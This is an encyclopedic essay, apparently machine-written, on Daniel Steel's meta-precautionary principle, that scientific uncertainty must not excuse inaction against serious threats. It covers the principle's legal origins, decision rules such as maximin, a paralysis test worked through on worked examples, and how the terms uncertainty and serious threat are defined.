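# The meta-precautionary principle that scientific uncertainty must not excuse inaction

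## What problem is the principle meant to solve?

The precautionary principle is a family of principles in environmental and health policy that call for protection against serious threats before science has settled whether or how they will occur. It addresses the problem that evidence of an activity's danger often becomes conclusive only after the activity has done its damage. Asbestos is the usual example. Regulators disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection. By the time researchers proved it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

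Proof of harm comes late partly because some diseases appear many years after exposure, and institutions add to the delay. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has pointed out that when a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker gains nothing by investigating its safety and may deliberately avoid doing so.

Waiting for better evidence is sometimes sensible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if a decision-maker expects to learn more, and one of the options is irreversible, the reversible options should be valued more highly because they keep other choices open. A government can still log a rainforest after biologists have studied it, but it cannot undo the logging. The same reasoning is a case against delay in dealing with greenhouse gases. The economists Chisholm and Clarke noted that these gases stay in the atmosphere for a century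 or more, so emissions during each year of further study add to a stock that later governments cannot easily remove.

### The founding texts

The principle's name comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Ekman's *Precautionary principle* traces the first serious legal discussion of it to the pollution of the North Sea in the 1970s. Acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer strengthened the case for it over the next decade, and by the early 1990s diplomats were writing it into international agreements.

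Commentators most often quote the formulation in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". A government can therefore accept Principle 15 and still reject a particular measure because it costs too much, but not because the proof is incomplete.

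Article 3.3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty of the same year, has nearly the same clause, but with the softer "should" in place of "shall" and a longer passage on keeping costs as low as possible. The clause follows a more positive statement that the parties "should take precautionary measures" to prevent or minimize the causes of climate change. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires states to take "appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures". The opinion is a weak test of how much the principle can do by itself, because the judges also found the risk to the climate "indisputably established".

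Campaigners wanted a stronger principle than the one in the Rio Declaration. In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They complained that under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, new products get the benefit of the doubt and victims have to prove that a product hurt them. Their statement, printed in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It adds that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof, and that the people a decision may affect should take part in making it.

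### Three versions of increasing strength

The Rio and Wingspread texts are often cited together, but they require different things. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, sorted the many formulations of the principle into three versions. These versions differ widely when applied to, for example, a pesticide that has caused tumours in rats but that nobody has studied in people.

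On the mildest version of the principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The agency in charge of the pesticide may not give the missing human data as its reason for leaving the product on sale, but it may do so for another reason, such as that the available substitutes are worse. The Rio Declaration contains this version. Wiener and Rogers accept it but point out that all decisions are made under uncertainty, so the real question, "what action to take", remains open.

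A more aggressive version holds that uncertainty justifies action. Under this version, the rat tumours and the gravity of cancer are together enough to call for some restriction, and the agency needs a reason to leave the pesticide alone. Wiener and Rogers cite the central sentence of the Wingspread Statement as an example. They object that if nobody knows what causes a harm, nobody knows which measures would prevent it.

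The most aggressive version shifts the burden and the standard of proof, keeping the pesticide off the market until its manufacturer shows that it poses no risk, or an acceptable one. Wiener and Rogers see merit in this because the manufacturer can usually produce the information most cheaply. But they warn that too high a standard of proof keeps harmless products off the market along with harmful ones. They add that a regulation is also a human activity with side effects, so its advocates would have to prove it safe before anyone could adopt it.

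The mildest version of the principle does not imply the next one, though it is easy to infer one from the other. Denying that uncertainty counts against acting does not give a reason to act, just as a witness's left-handedness is no reason either to believe or to disbelieve her. The reason to act has to come from the size of the threat, the evidence so far and the cost of the remedy.

Official policy has mostly favored mild versions of the principle. Wiener and Rogers read the European Commission's February 2000 statement of its position as starting from the claim that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The Commission also required measures to be proportionate, officials to compare each measure's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and research to continue after a measure took effect. Wiener and Rogers thought this was much closer to American practice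 than the disputes of the time suggested, even though the United States had never adopted the principle as a general basis for regulation and had insisted on qualifying the version in the climate treaty.

### False negatives and false positives

A regulator who has to decide before the evidence is complete can make two kinds of mistake. One is a false negative, treating something harmful as harmless, as happened in the early handling of asbestos. The other is a false positive, treating something harmless as harmful, which costs money, restricts freedom, and can harm people's health if the restricted product would have done them good.

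With a given body of evidence, a regulator that demands stronger proof before it restricts anything will restrict fewer harmless products but miss more dangerous ones, and a regulator that accepts weaker proof will do the reverse. In the Benzene case of 1980, the United States Supreme Court moved American workplace regulation toward requiring stronger proof. It ruled that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could not act on conjecture and first had to demonstrate a "significant risk".

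Scientists also tend to risk missing a real connection rather than accept a false one. They assume that two things are unconnected until they have strong evidence otherwise, because a false claim misleads the work that builds on it, while a missed connection only slows progress and may be found later. But if a regulator applies the same standard, it will classify a real hazard as no hazard when the data are thin, and people will go on breathing or eating it. Several philosophers have therefore argued that regulators should prefer false positives to false negatives, whatever laboratory scientists do.

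Talbot Page argued for that preference in 1978 on the grounds that false negatives damage health and the environment, while false positives cost only money. Wiener and Rogers reply that precautions can damage health too. For example, surgeons who give antibiotics before operations prevent infections but also help resistant bacteria spread. The reply is sound, and it rules out always preferring false positives. Whether the two errors are equally common or equally serious still has to be settled by evidence.

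Which mistake a government fears more seems to depend on the particular risk. Wiener and Rogers compared American and European rules across many risks and found that Europe was stricter about growth hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease in donated blood.

### Choosing with and without probabilities

A decision rule is a procedure for using the available evidence to determine which option to choose, or which options are allowed. Regulators know cost-benefit analysis best. The analyst lists the possible results of each policy, puts a value on each result (usually in money, often by estimating what people would pay for it), multiplies each value by the result's probability and adds up the products. The analyst then recommends the policy whose expected benefits most exceed its expected costs.

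Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, which are not always available. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. An insurer can measure the chance of a house fire because thousands of similar houses have stood for years and some have burned. Knight wrote that there is no such group of cases to count when a situation is "in a high degree unique". Whether a chance can be measured has little to do with how likely the harm is. Wiener and Rogers illustrated this by comparing death by lightning with death from mobile-phone radiation. Both may be improbable, but lightning deaths are recorded, while in 2002 researchers were unsure whether phones caused brain tumours at all. Decision theorists also speak of ignorance, where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Before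 1974, nobody weighing the merits of chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants would have listed the loss of the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

In 1997 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised an example that shows how the difference affects a decision. A lake seems to be dying. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing, and scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. Hansson assigns a value of −5 to the harm that iron acetate would do to some extent to land animals that drink from the lake, and −12 to the death of the lake.

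| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Suppose first that records of many similar lakes let ecologists put the chances of the three cases at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Adding iron then has an expected value of −7.4 and doing nothing has one of −8.4, so the authorities should add it. If the first two chances are 30 and 50 per cent instead, the expected value of adding iron is still −7.4 but that of doing nothing rises to −6, so they should do nothing. The two options have equal expected value when the chance that iron would save the lake is five in twelve, or about 42 per cent.

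Without the records, officials would have three scientific opinions and no way to weight them, so they could not do the calculation. They could make up the probabilities, which Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy because it treats the world as a casino with known odds. Or they could commission studies and wait, but if the first opinion is right, the lake would keep dying without treatment.

Other decision rules need no probabilities. Maximin, which several writers have proposed as an exact form of the precautionary principle, compares the worst result of each option and picks the least bad. The worst result is −17 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same case, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding iron falls short by at most 5, while doing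 nothing falls short by 7 if iron would have saved the lake, so minimax regret recommends adding it. Hansson thinks maximin is the properly cautious rule because it avoids the worst outcome. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through caution.

So uncertainty alone does not settle what to do about the lake, and two rules that can both handle it may recommend different actions. But officials who leave the lake alone because maximin recommends it differ greatly from officials who do so because their method has produced no answer, since uncertainty has kept only the second group from making a decision.

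In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel builds his account of precaution on that difference. He gives the name "meta-precautionary principle" to the mild claim that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, and treats it as a limit on which decision rules may be used. Much of the book is a reply to critics who say the precautionary principle is trivial when read weakly and incoherent when read strongly.

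## What does the principle require, and of whom?

Steel calls his principle that uncertainty must not excuse inaction "meta" because it restricts the rules a regulator may use to choose a policy, without telling her which policy to choose. In his example, she has to decide whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. The principle does not favour any of these limits, but it requires her to avoid any decision rule that is "susceptible to paralysis by scientific uncertainty".

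Two regulators can therefore comply with the principle and still set different limits for arsenic in drinking water. One may give more weight to the cost of filtering small towns' water and choose 10, while the other gives more weight to preventing cancers and chooses 5. Even a regulator who keeps the limit at 50 may comply, if she weighed what toxicologists knew about arsenic against the cost of removing it and found that 50 was best. She does not comply if she keeps it at 50 because her rule requires toxicologists to agree on how many cancers low doses cause, and they have not agreed.

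Reading the principle as a limit on rules also avoids the old difficulty of identifying it with a particular rule. Some writers have equated the precautionary principle with maximin and others with minimax regret, but Steel objects that a principle for guiding policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other, as these did over Hansson's lake. He also rejects the idea that there are many precautionary principles for different circumstances, because that would leave unexplained why all of them are precautionary. A limit on rules can provide part of the explanation, since both maximin and minimax regret can be applied without probabilities.

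### Whom the principle binds

The principle limits which decision rules are acceptable, so it applies first to the people who choose those rules. In environmental policy, these are more often legislators and heads of government than the officials who decide about a particular chemical. In February 1981, for example, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which directed federal agencies to subject new regulations to cost-benefit analysis. An official who could not regulate a solvent because she lacked the figures for that analysis would have been following a rule that someone else chose. Agencies share the responsibility where the law lets them decide how much evidence is enough.

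The principle by itself places no duty on manufacturers. A government could comply by requiring them to show that their products are safe before selling them, or by having public laboratories test the products and acting on the results.

Laws that follow from such a general requirement will probably be rather coarse. The philosopher Klein, like Steel, takes the precautionary principle to be a norm about norms. He expects that extending it to animal sentience, as Jonathan Birch proposes, would produce laws less finely graded than one would hope.

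It is less clear how far the principle extends beyond environmental and health policy. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that Steel also discusses preemptive war and a motorcyclist's decision to ride without a helmet. But Steel's argument for precaution rests on the history of government policy on health and the environment. Boyer thinks the argument might extend to other cases, such as a driver who knows he usually overestimates his skill, but each extension would need its own evidence.

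Even within environmental policy, Steel distinguishes what the precautionary principle recommends from whether a government should follow that recommendation in a particular context. A government could therefore agree that the principle recommends a restriction but have a weightier reason, such as a legal obligation, not to impose it.

### A test in five steps

One can check in five steps whether a decision rule complies with the principle. The steps follow from Steel's wording, but the division and notation are not his.

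1. Take a decision rule, D.
2. Take a serious threat, T.
3. Describe the evidence about T at the time of the decision, E, including what scientists do not yet know.
4. Work out D(T, E), the set of options that the rule allows. The rule produces inaction if this set is empty, or if it contains nothing except leaving things as they are or waiting for more research.
5. If the rule produces inaction, find out whether the gaps in the evidence are responsible. Let E⁺ be the same evidence with the gaps closed. Every existing finding and estimate stays as it is, except that scientists have now confirmed it, and where an estimate was missing they have supplied one that fits the rest. If D(T, E⁺) would be a precaution, uncertainty caused the inaction. If D(T, E⁺) would still be inaction, the cause lies elsewhere, for example in the cost of the remedy.

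D is susceptible to paralysis if there is a serious threat T for which D(T, E) is inaction and D(T, E⁺) is a precaution.

The fifth step closes the gaps without changing what the evidence indicates, because almost any sensible rule would recommend action if a threat turned out to be much worse than it had looked. Suppose a rule recommends leaving a dam alone because engineers put the chance of its collapse at one in a million. It would recommend repairs if they put the chance at one in ten, but that only means the rule is sensitive to evidence. The rule is susceptible to paralysis if it would recommend repairs once engineers had confirmed the one-in-a-million estimate.

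One serious case is enough to show that a rule can stall. But Steel says only that regulators should "avoid" such rules, so they could still keep a rule that would stall only in far-fetched cases.

### Four rules put to the test

Consider again the pesticide that has caused tumours in rats and that nobody has studied in people. Suppose a safe substitute exists but costs farmers more. The numbers below are invented and stand for how bad each result would be.

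| | The pesticide causes cancer in people | The pesticide is harmless to people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pesticide | −20 | 0 |
| Switch to the substitute | −4 | −4 |

**Regulate only on proof.** The rat tumours suggest but do not prove that the pesticide causes cancer in people, so under this rule it stays on sale. If researchers confirmed that it does, the rule would require a restriction. The evidence would point the same way in both cases and the costs would be the same, so the rule fails the test because the missing proof alone produced the inaction.

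A cost-benefit analysis that needs an estimate for every outcome also violates the principle, even though it does not require proof. Let p be the probability that the pesticide causes cancer in people. Keeping it has an expected value of −20p and switching has one of −4, so the analysis recommends switching if p is above 0.2. But suppose toxicologists will not estimate p without human data. The analysis then has no result, and in practice the pesticide stays on sale because it is already there. If they had estimated p at 0.3, keeping the pesticide would have had an expected value of −6 and the analysis would have recommended switching.

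Maximin recommends switching, because the worst result of switching is −4 and the worst result of keeping the pesticide is −20, and it needs no value for p. It also passes in the case of Hansson's lake, where it recommends doing nothing. If ecologists supplied reliable probabilities for the three opinions about the lake, maximin would still recommend doing nothing, because it doesn't use probabilities. If they instead discovered that iron would certainly save the lake, maximin would recommend adding it, but that discovery would change what the evidence indicates.

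Maximin needs a list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Anyone who applied it to chlorofluorocarbons before the threat to the ozone layer was recognized would have compared the wrong outcomes. An analyst who knew the list was incomplete and refused to apply the rule until someone had completed it would still be stuck for lack of evidence.

A rule can also pass the test and still be a poor rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the 15 is 99 per cent likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the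 threats are realistic. Steel replies that decisions in such cases are easy and several other rules lead to the same choice, so the restricted rule is little help with harder cases.

Under one of Steel's sample versions of the precautionary principle, people should replace an activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm. The rat tumours are some scientific evidence, cancer is often irreversible, and a substitute is available, so this version recommends the switch. It requires neither proof nor a value for p, and it satisfies the meta-precautionary principle. But if a legislature replaced "some scientific evidence" with "conclusive scientific evidence", the result would be the rule of regulating only on proof, which can lead to paralysis even if it is called precautionary.

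### Cost-benefit analysis on its own

The case against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone is central to Steel's account. Steel (2011), in *Robust Decision Making and the Dilemma Objection to the Precautionary Principle*, describes three ways the precautionary principle differs from cost-benefit analysis, which uses a single scale of value, needs an informative probability for every outcome, and compares only options already listed, with no procedure for finding better ones.

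The need for probabilities conflicts with the meta-precautionary principle, as the pesticide example shows. A single scale can cause the same problem when, for example, nobody can put a credible price on the loss of a species, because the analyst then cannot finish the calculation. The fixed list of options is a different kind of defect because it does not delay the analysis. An analyst who compares the pesticide with one expensive substitute may recommend keeping it when nobody has looked for a cheap one.

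A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that probabilities are never really missing. Experts can always state how confident they are that the pesticide causes cancer in people, and if their best guess is 0.3, the analysis favors the switch. This is a good reply to the charge of paralysis, because an analysis that accepts guesses gives the same result whether or not scientists have confirmed them, and so passes the test. The meta-precautionary principle therefore excludes cost-benefit analysis only where its users insist on well-founded estimates.

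Critics of cost-benefit analysis have other objections to the use of guesses. One is Hansson's tuxedo fallacy, the mistake of treating a guessed probability of 0.3 as if it were as exact as the odds in roulette. Another is that officials who must defend their figures against a hostile industry have a reason to order another study first, so an agency may delay its analysis even when guesses would be enough to do it. Defenders of the precautionary principle go further. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) describes them as holding that when science is uncertain and the outcome may be catastrophic, a government should not maximize expected value even if it can turn expert judgments into fairly precise probabilities. That claim is about which decision rule is best, so the argument about paralysis is not enough to support it.

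The meta-precautionary principle excludes making well-founded cost-benefit analysis the only way for a regulation to gain approval. It allows a government to use the method for speed limits or lightning conductors, where the records are good, and to switch to another rule where they are poor. This combined procedure would satisfy the principle as long as the second rule did.

### Barring an argument or barring a rule

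Other philosophers have read the uncertainty clause in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as a rule of debate. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes "prescriptive" versions of the principle, which call for some action, from "argumentative" versions, which only settle which arguments count as valid. It classes Principle 15 as argumentative and calls it "a restriction on dialogue". On this reading, a delegate at a negotiation may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay a measure.

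They find such a restriction uninteresting. In their view it does little more than forbid arguments from ignorance, which infer that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true and which philosophers generally regard as fallacies anyway. They also note that the European Chemical Industry Council moved from a prescriptive version in 1995 to an argumentative one in 1999, so the chemical industry had evidently come to accept the argumentative version.

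The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this reading and Steel's under one heading, but the same procedure can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose a committee is reviewing a solvent, and its rules forbid it to restrict anything without a full estimate of the cancers caused at each dose. The members learn that the estimate will take another two years, and they adjourn. The committee complies with the argumentative reading, because no member has argued that uncertainty is a reason to wait. But its rule fails Steel's requirement, because the solvent stays on sale while the evidence is incomplete.

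Conversely, members of another committee might argue from the lack of proof at every meeting, while its rules automatically restrict any solvent that causes tumours in animals. These members would violate the argumentative reading, but the lack of proof would not prevent the restrictions. An agency could satisfy the argumentative reading by changing what its officials say, but to satisfy Steel's requirement it would have to change how it makes decisions. Whether his requirement is demanding enough to matter depends on how many real procedures fail it.

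The philosopher Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, also proposes a "meta" precautionary principle, but a different one. His version is that people should reduce their future exposure to dangerous uncertainty, so that they need the precautionary principle less often. Suppose a company wants to release a new family of long-lasting chemicals, and nobody has evidence that they are harmful. Read would refuse, because the release itself would create a new uncertainty, and he thinks we can rightly avoid new forms of pollution without evidence against them. Steel's principle does not call for a refusal here, because it applies only once there is a serious threat, and then only to the rules for dealing with that threat.

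Read also holds that uncertainty is a positive reason to act. The less we know about the climate, he argues, the more room there is for a devastating worst case, so people who distrust climate models should be more eager to cut emissions. He admits that if the models are unreliable, things may also turn out much better than expected. His argument works only where the possible loss is far greater than the possible gain, and he restricts it to such cases. Steel's principle doesn't treat uncertainty as a positive reason to act, so it doesn't need this restriction.

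### Building a rule that passes

After rejecting decision rules that let scientific uncertainty delay action, a regulator still needs a rule for setting the arsenic limit. Steel's other two core themes, the "tripod" and proportionality, are meant to help her construct one.

The tripod consists of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. A version of the precautionary principle fills in all three: if an activity threatens a harm of this kind, and the evidence for the threat is at least this good, take this precaution. Sandin and colleagues analyse precautionary rules in nearly the same way, but add a fourth element, how binding the precaution is. Steel lets the three parts vary from case to case. According to Boyer, he prefers this version: if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe, governments should phase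 out or significantly restrict the activity.

The meta-precautionary principle limits how a regulator may fill in the tripod, mainly by excluding knowledge conditions so demanding that a serious threat could go on for years without meeting them. Without a further constraint, though, she could react to any possible harm. Another of Steel's sample versions is to ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. This version recommends banning the pesticide because it might cause such harm, but it also recommends against the ban because without the pesticide a harvest might fail and people might starve.

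Critics often cite such cases to show that the principle is incoherent. As a partial remedy, Sandin and colleagues suggest that regulators set a minimum probability below which the principle does not apply. A regulator could then ignore, for example, a food colouring that gives a person a one in ten billion billion chance of cancer over a lifetime. Steel replies that this does not remove the contradiction, because the probability of a precaution's side effects may also exceed the minimum. He also rejects the remedy of considering only the danger that prompted the decision. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics against infection would then not have to consider resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for leaving them out.

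His own remedy is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the precaution it calls for. If it does, the regulator has to ask for better evidence or choose a milder precaution, such as replacing the pesticide over ten years. Efficiency requires the regulator to prefer the less costly of the precautions that a version can consistently recommend.

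Consistency also limits what people can justify by appealing to precaution. In Steel's example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle cannot justify a preemptive war if no version of it can consistently recommend one in those circumstances. A supporter of the invasion would have trouble meeting this condition, because if weak evidence of danger were enough to justify the war, equally weak evidence of the war's own dangers would probably have counted against it.

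Consistency favors a stricter knowledge condition, while the meta-precautionary principle favors a weaker one. The more evidence a version requires, the less likely the side effects of its own precaution are to meet the condition, so a version that required proof would hardly ever contradict itself. But it would also hardly ever recommend anything in time, so the meta-precautionary principle prevents a regulator from achieving consistency this way. The principle also affects efficiency, because Steel says that uncertainty about which policy is cheaper must not become a ground for continual delay. If two measures would both protect the water supply and economists disagree about their costs, the regulator should adopt one of them based on present estimates.

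Even a version of the principle that never recommends against its own precaution may give inconsistent recommendations over several choices. Stefánsson proved this for versions that ignore small differences in the likelihood of catastrophe. Suppose a country can choose among three energy policies with a 1, 2 and 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each step up in risk also makes the country richer. The government ignores a difference of one percentage point but not a difference of two. It then prefers the second policy to the first and the third to the second, because each step makes the country richer and adds too little risk to count. But it also prefers the first to the third, because a difference of two points counts. Every policy is worse than some other policy, so the government has no best choice.

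The government is as stuck as if it were paralyzed by uncertainty, but uncertainty is not the cause, since confirming the three percentages would not help. Steel accepts that his interpretation implies the kind of rule that Stefánsson discusses. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes the result to show which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution has to give up. One candidate is the assumption that enough ordinary wealth can always make up for a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. The result does not affect the meta-precautionary principle, which does not rank policies, and Stefánsson explicitly sets that reading aside.

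### The recipe applied to a carbon tax

Steel also gives a method, summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for choosing which version of the principle to use. The regulator selects a safety target, defines the harm condition as a failure to meet it, and then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that gives a consistent version. Steel uses a carbon tax as an example.

The target here is to avoid a climate catastrophe. He calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. The regulator then tries knowledge conditions, starting with the weakest, and checks whether greenhouse gas emissions and the tax each meet them.

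| Knowledge condition | Do emissions meet it? | Does the tax meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe is conceivable | Yes | Yes | Inconsistent |
| There is a scientifically plausible mechanism for a catastrophe | Yes | No | Consistent |
| A well-confirmed model predicts a catastrophe | Open to dispute | No | Consistent, but more demanding than necessary |

The weakest condition is too easy to meet, because anyone can imagine a chain of events in which a tax on fuel brings down the world economy. The next condition distinguishes climate change from the tax. Climate scientists can explain how emissions trap heat, and how the heat could flood coasts and ruin harvests, but Steel finds little basis for a corresponding fear about the tax. He uses an estimate that an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's gross domestic product by 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. If the world economy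 grows by 2 per cent a year, the tax would delay it in reaching any given size by between six months and two years.

The recipe puts the meta-precautionary principle into practice by stopping at the plausible mechanism. The version is already consistent at that point, and a regulator who went on to the third condition would have to wait for a model that climate scientists might take decades to confirm.

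The same version helps to decide how severe the precaution should be. An immediate ban on fossil fuels would stop tractors, fertilizer plants and many power stations, which could plausibly cause a famine, so this version counts against the ban. A token tax of a few cents a tonne would cost much less than an effective one, but emissions, and therefore the threat, would continue almost unchanged. If an effective tax and a system of tradable permits would both meet the target, efficiency is a reason to choose the cheaper one, and disagreement among economists about which is cheaper would not justify delaying both.

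Boyer notes that a regulator still could not apply the result without discussion or value judgments. Someone has to set the safety target, which the recipe takes as given, and decide what counts as a catastrophe. A finance minister who thought that losing 3.5 per cent of the world's output would itself be one could argue that the tax might cause a catastrophe through a plausible mechanism. She would then have to demand stronger evidence about the climate or look for a milder measure, and she could defend either choice with the same recipe.

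## What count as uncertainty, a serious threat and inaction?

Two governments could both promise that uncertainty will never excuse inaction against a serious threat and still disagree about almost every case, because they can define "uncertainty", "serious threat" and "inaction" differently. Luján and Todt (2011), in *Precaution*, distinguish three interpretations of the precautionary principle and find that these interpretations are closely related to different understandings of scientific uncertainty. The other two terms are just as open to interpretation. A ministry can admit that the evidence about a chemical is incomplete but still say that the threat is not serious, or that its research programme counts as action.

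### Three meanings of uncertainty

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies use it to value rules that cut emissions. They derive it from computer models that link emissions to temperature, and temperature to economic damage. In 2010 a working group of United States agencies ran three such models many thousands of times with varied inputs. It published values from about $5 to $65 a tonne, with a central value of $21.

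Suppose an agency has drafted a fuel-economy standard that is worth adopting at $21 a tonne, but puts it off. It might give one of these reasons:

- It cannot be sure how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide will do.
- Nobody can say how probable the different amounts of damage are.
- The models supply probabilities, but nobody has been able to test their predictions of damage.

If uncertainty means that no outcome is sure, the meta-precautionary principle excludes only the first reason for inaction. An agency that gives the third reason would act if it had a well-tested model, even one that left the exact damage unsure, so it is not holding back because the outcome is unsure. Critics who call the principle trivial have this meaning of uncertainty in mind. They argue, as Steel reports, that no reasonable person would demand complete certainty before taking precautions.

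Decision theorists usually speak of uncertainty when they can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under that definition, the principle excludes the second reason but not the third, because the model runs assign a probability to every level of damage.

Steel, whom Boyer quotes, defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose ability to predict the matter in question is empirically well confirmed. Climate scientists have checked their models of warming against more than a century of temperature records, but economists have had no such chance to check their estimates of what four degrees of warming would do to the world economy. The damage figures are therefore uncertain in Steel's sense, so the principle excludes the third reason for inaction. It also excludes the other two, since an agency that insisted on certainty or on well-founded probabilities would also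 fail to act wherever no tested model exists.

Boyer notes that uncertainty in this sense is a matter of degree. A regulator can still apply the principle without first sorting cases into certain and uncertain ones, because she only has to check that her decision rule still gives an answer as the models get worse. A better objection is that some gaps in knowledge are not missing models. A well-controlled experiment might show that a pesticide kills bees without letting anyone predict how many will die. "Model" therefore has to include a well-tested finding about cause and effect, or the definition will miss some of the most common cases regulators face.

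### Can a probability be unknown?

Steel argues that the decision-theoretic definition fails because it is unclear what it means to know a probability. If a probability is a person's degree of belief, she can always find it by asking herself what odds she would accept, so no probability is ever unknown and the principle never applies. If a probability is a frequency, such as the share of wooden houses that burn each year, nobody knows the probabilities for a warming planet, because there is only one. The principle then applies to nearly everything except insurance and casinos. A sensible definition has to say which probabilities are good enough to count as known, and the obvious answer is those from a well-tested model.

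The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats an example from Jon Elster that makes the degree-of-belief reading look strained. A political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubts that anyone would act on it.

A defender of the older definition can appeal to the Ellsberg paradox, which suggests that people do not always have a probability to report. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 if it wins.

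| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B, and most choose D over C. Let *b* be the probability that someone who makes both choices gives to black. Choosing A over B means that *b* is less than 1/3. Bet C wins unless the ball is black, so its chance of winning is 1 − *b*. Choosing D over C means that 1 − *b* is less than 2/3. Then *b* is greater than 1/3, so no value of *b* fits both choices.

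These people may be making a mistake, since how people choose may differ from how they ought to, but their choices also follow from a usable rule. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, recommends that regulators use mathematical tools that don't require precise probabilities where assigning them would be inappropriate. One of these, his "α-precautionary principle", takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Suppose a person gives the worst case a weight of 60 per cent. Bet A is worth $33, and B is worth 40 per cent of $67, or about $27, so she chooses A. Bet D is worth $67, and C is worth 60 per cent of $33 plus 40 per cent of $100, or $60, so she chooses D. She is consistent, although she has no single probability for black.

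The urn is an example of what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, where the decision-maker knows the limits of a quantity but not the probabilities of the values between them. He points out that the limits are sometimes enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it, whatever the probabilities. Likewise, a measure that costs $3 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevents would be justified at every value the American working group published, while one that costs $30 would need a further argument. Sunstein admits that this method fails where the possible costs and benefits both range from zero to enormous, as some people believe they do for artificial intelligence.

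The paradox counts against the claim that everyone always has a probability for everything. It does not help with the social cost of carbon, where the models produce exact probabilities that nobody has tested. A supporter of the older definition could say that such probabilities are not really known, but then "known" means something close to "well confirmed" and the two definitions are nearly the same. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* (2017) lists both as alternative conditions under which people generally take the precautionary principle to apply. Steel's wording is safer for the meta-precautionary principle, because an agency cannot escape the principle by producing a number.

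### How bad is serious?

An agency can also escape the principle by denying that a threat is serious. Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that precautionary rules depend mostly on terms such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible", which Steel largely leaves undefined.

Manson's main example is the carbon tax. He grants that we are all inclined to agree with Steel that climate change could be catastrophic and that the tax would not be, but replies that two easy cases do not make the concept clear. One would be a catastrophe for health and the other for the economy, and nobody has said how to compare them. If the tax cost 15 per cent of world output instead of 3.5 or less, or if climate change severely harmed two hundred thousand people instead of many millions, a finance minister could not tell from Steel's remarks which to call a catastrophe.

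"Irreversible" is no easier to define. Manson infers from Steel's usage that Steel means damage from which recovery takes a long time, and asks, "how long is too long?" A polluted river may recover in twenty years and a polluted aquifer in several hundred, while an extinct species never recovers. A strict definition would cover the extinction but not the pollution, and it would also cover the felling of a garden tree, since that particular tree cannot be restored.

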